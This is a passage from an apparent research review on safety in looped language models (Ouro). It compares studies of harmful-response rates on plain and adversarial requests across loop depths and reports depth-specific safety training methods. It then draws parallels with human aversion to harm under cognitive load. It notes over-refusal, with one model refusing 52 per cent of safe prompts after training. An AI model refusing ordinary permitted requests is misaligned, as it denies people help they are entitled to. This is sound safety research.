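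A second study of Ouro did not find a steady fall in harmful responses as loops were added. *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used different prompts and another judge, and did not filter out broken text. The released Ouro-1.4B gave harmful responses to 25.9 per cent of plain requests at one loop, 39.3 at two, 26.9 at three and 24.4 at four, whereas Azizi and colleagues had found a steady fall from 27.0 to 7.9 per cent in the same model. On adversarial requests, both sizes of Ouro were more dangerous at four loops than at one, the reverse of what would be expected if a shortage of computation weakened refusal. A model with more loops may be better at following such requests, much as larger models can follow unusual inputs that their safety training never covered.

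Training every depth is not enough to fix the problem either. Wang and colleagues trained models to prefer one of two responses and averaged the training signal over all four loops. This worked no better than using the last loop alone. In 44 per cent of the pairs both responses were unsafe, so the preferred one was often not an example of refusal, whereas Azizi's training data included refusals.

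Wang and colleagues had more success with a method that also labelled each response as safe or unsafe and gave loops two to four their own small sets of weights. Harmful responses to plain requests fell to 1.5 per cent or less at those depths. At one loop, which the method did not train directly, they stayed at 15 to 17 per cent, as the generalisation account would predict. Selectivity was again the main weakness, since at two loops the smaller model refused 52 per cent of the safe prompts in one test set, up from 8 per cent.

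### Aversion to harm in people

In Greene's theory, people under cognitive load keep their aversion to harm but lose some of their ability to weigh outcomes. The ordinary models with a layer or two removed look a little like this, because they kept refusing while their maths deteriorated. The looped models look like the opposite, because they still recognised harm but recognising it no longer led them to refuse.

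Experiments on people rarely separate noticing a harm from refusing to cause it. Conway and Gawronski inferred aversion from how often participants rejected a harmful act, so a participant who felt the aversion and ignored it would have counted as having none. The closest human parallel to the classifier is probably Białek and De Neys's finding that people under load remained sensitive to the conflict between two moral considerations. Neither result shows whether load can make people who notice a harm less likely to refuse to cause it.

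If people's aversion to harm is as robust as Greene supposes, that may be partly because of how they learn it. Children learn not to hurt others while tired, hurried and distracted as well as while calm, which is more like training a model at random depths than training it at the final loop. Running fewer loops is only loosely comparable to cognitive load, because it reduces all of a model's processing, including its reading of the request, while remembering a string of digits mainly occupies one part of working memory. Sleep deprivation is a closer match, but the studies of it measured how long people took to judge, not whether they still recognised a harm they went on to accept.
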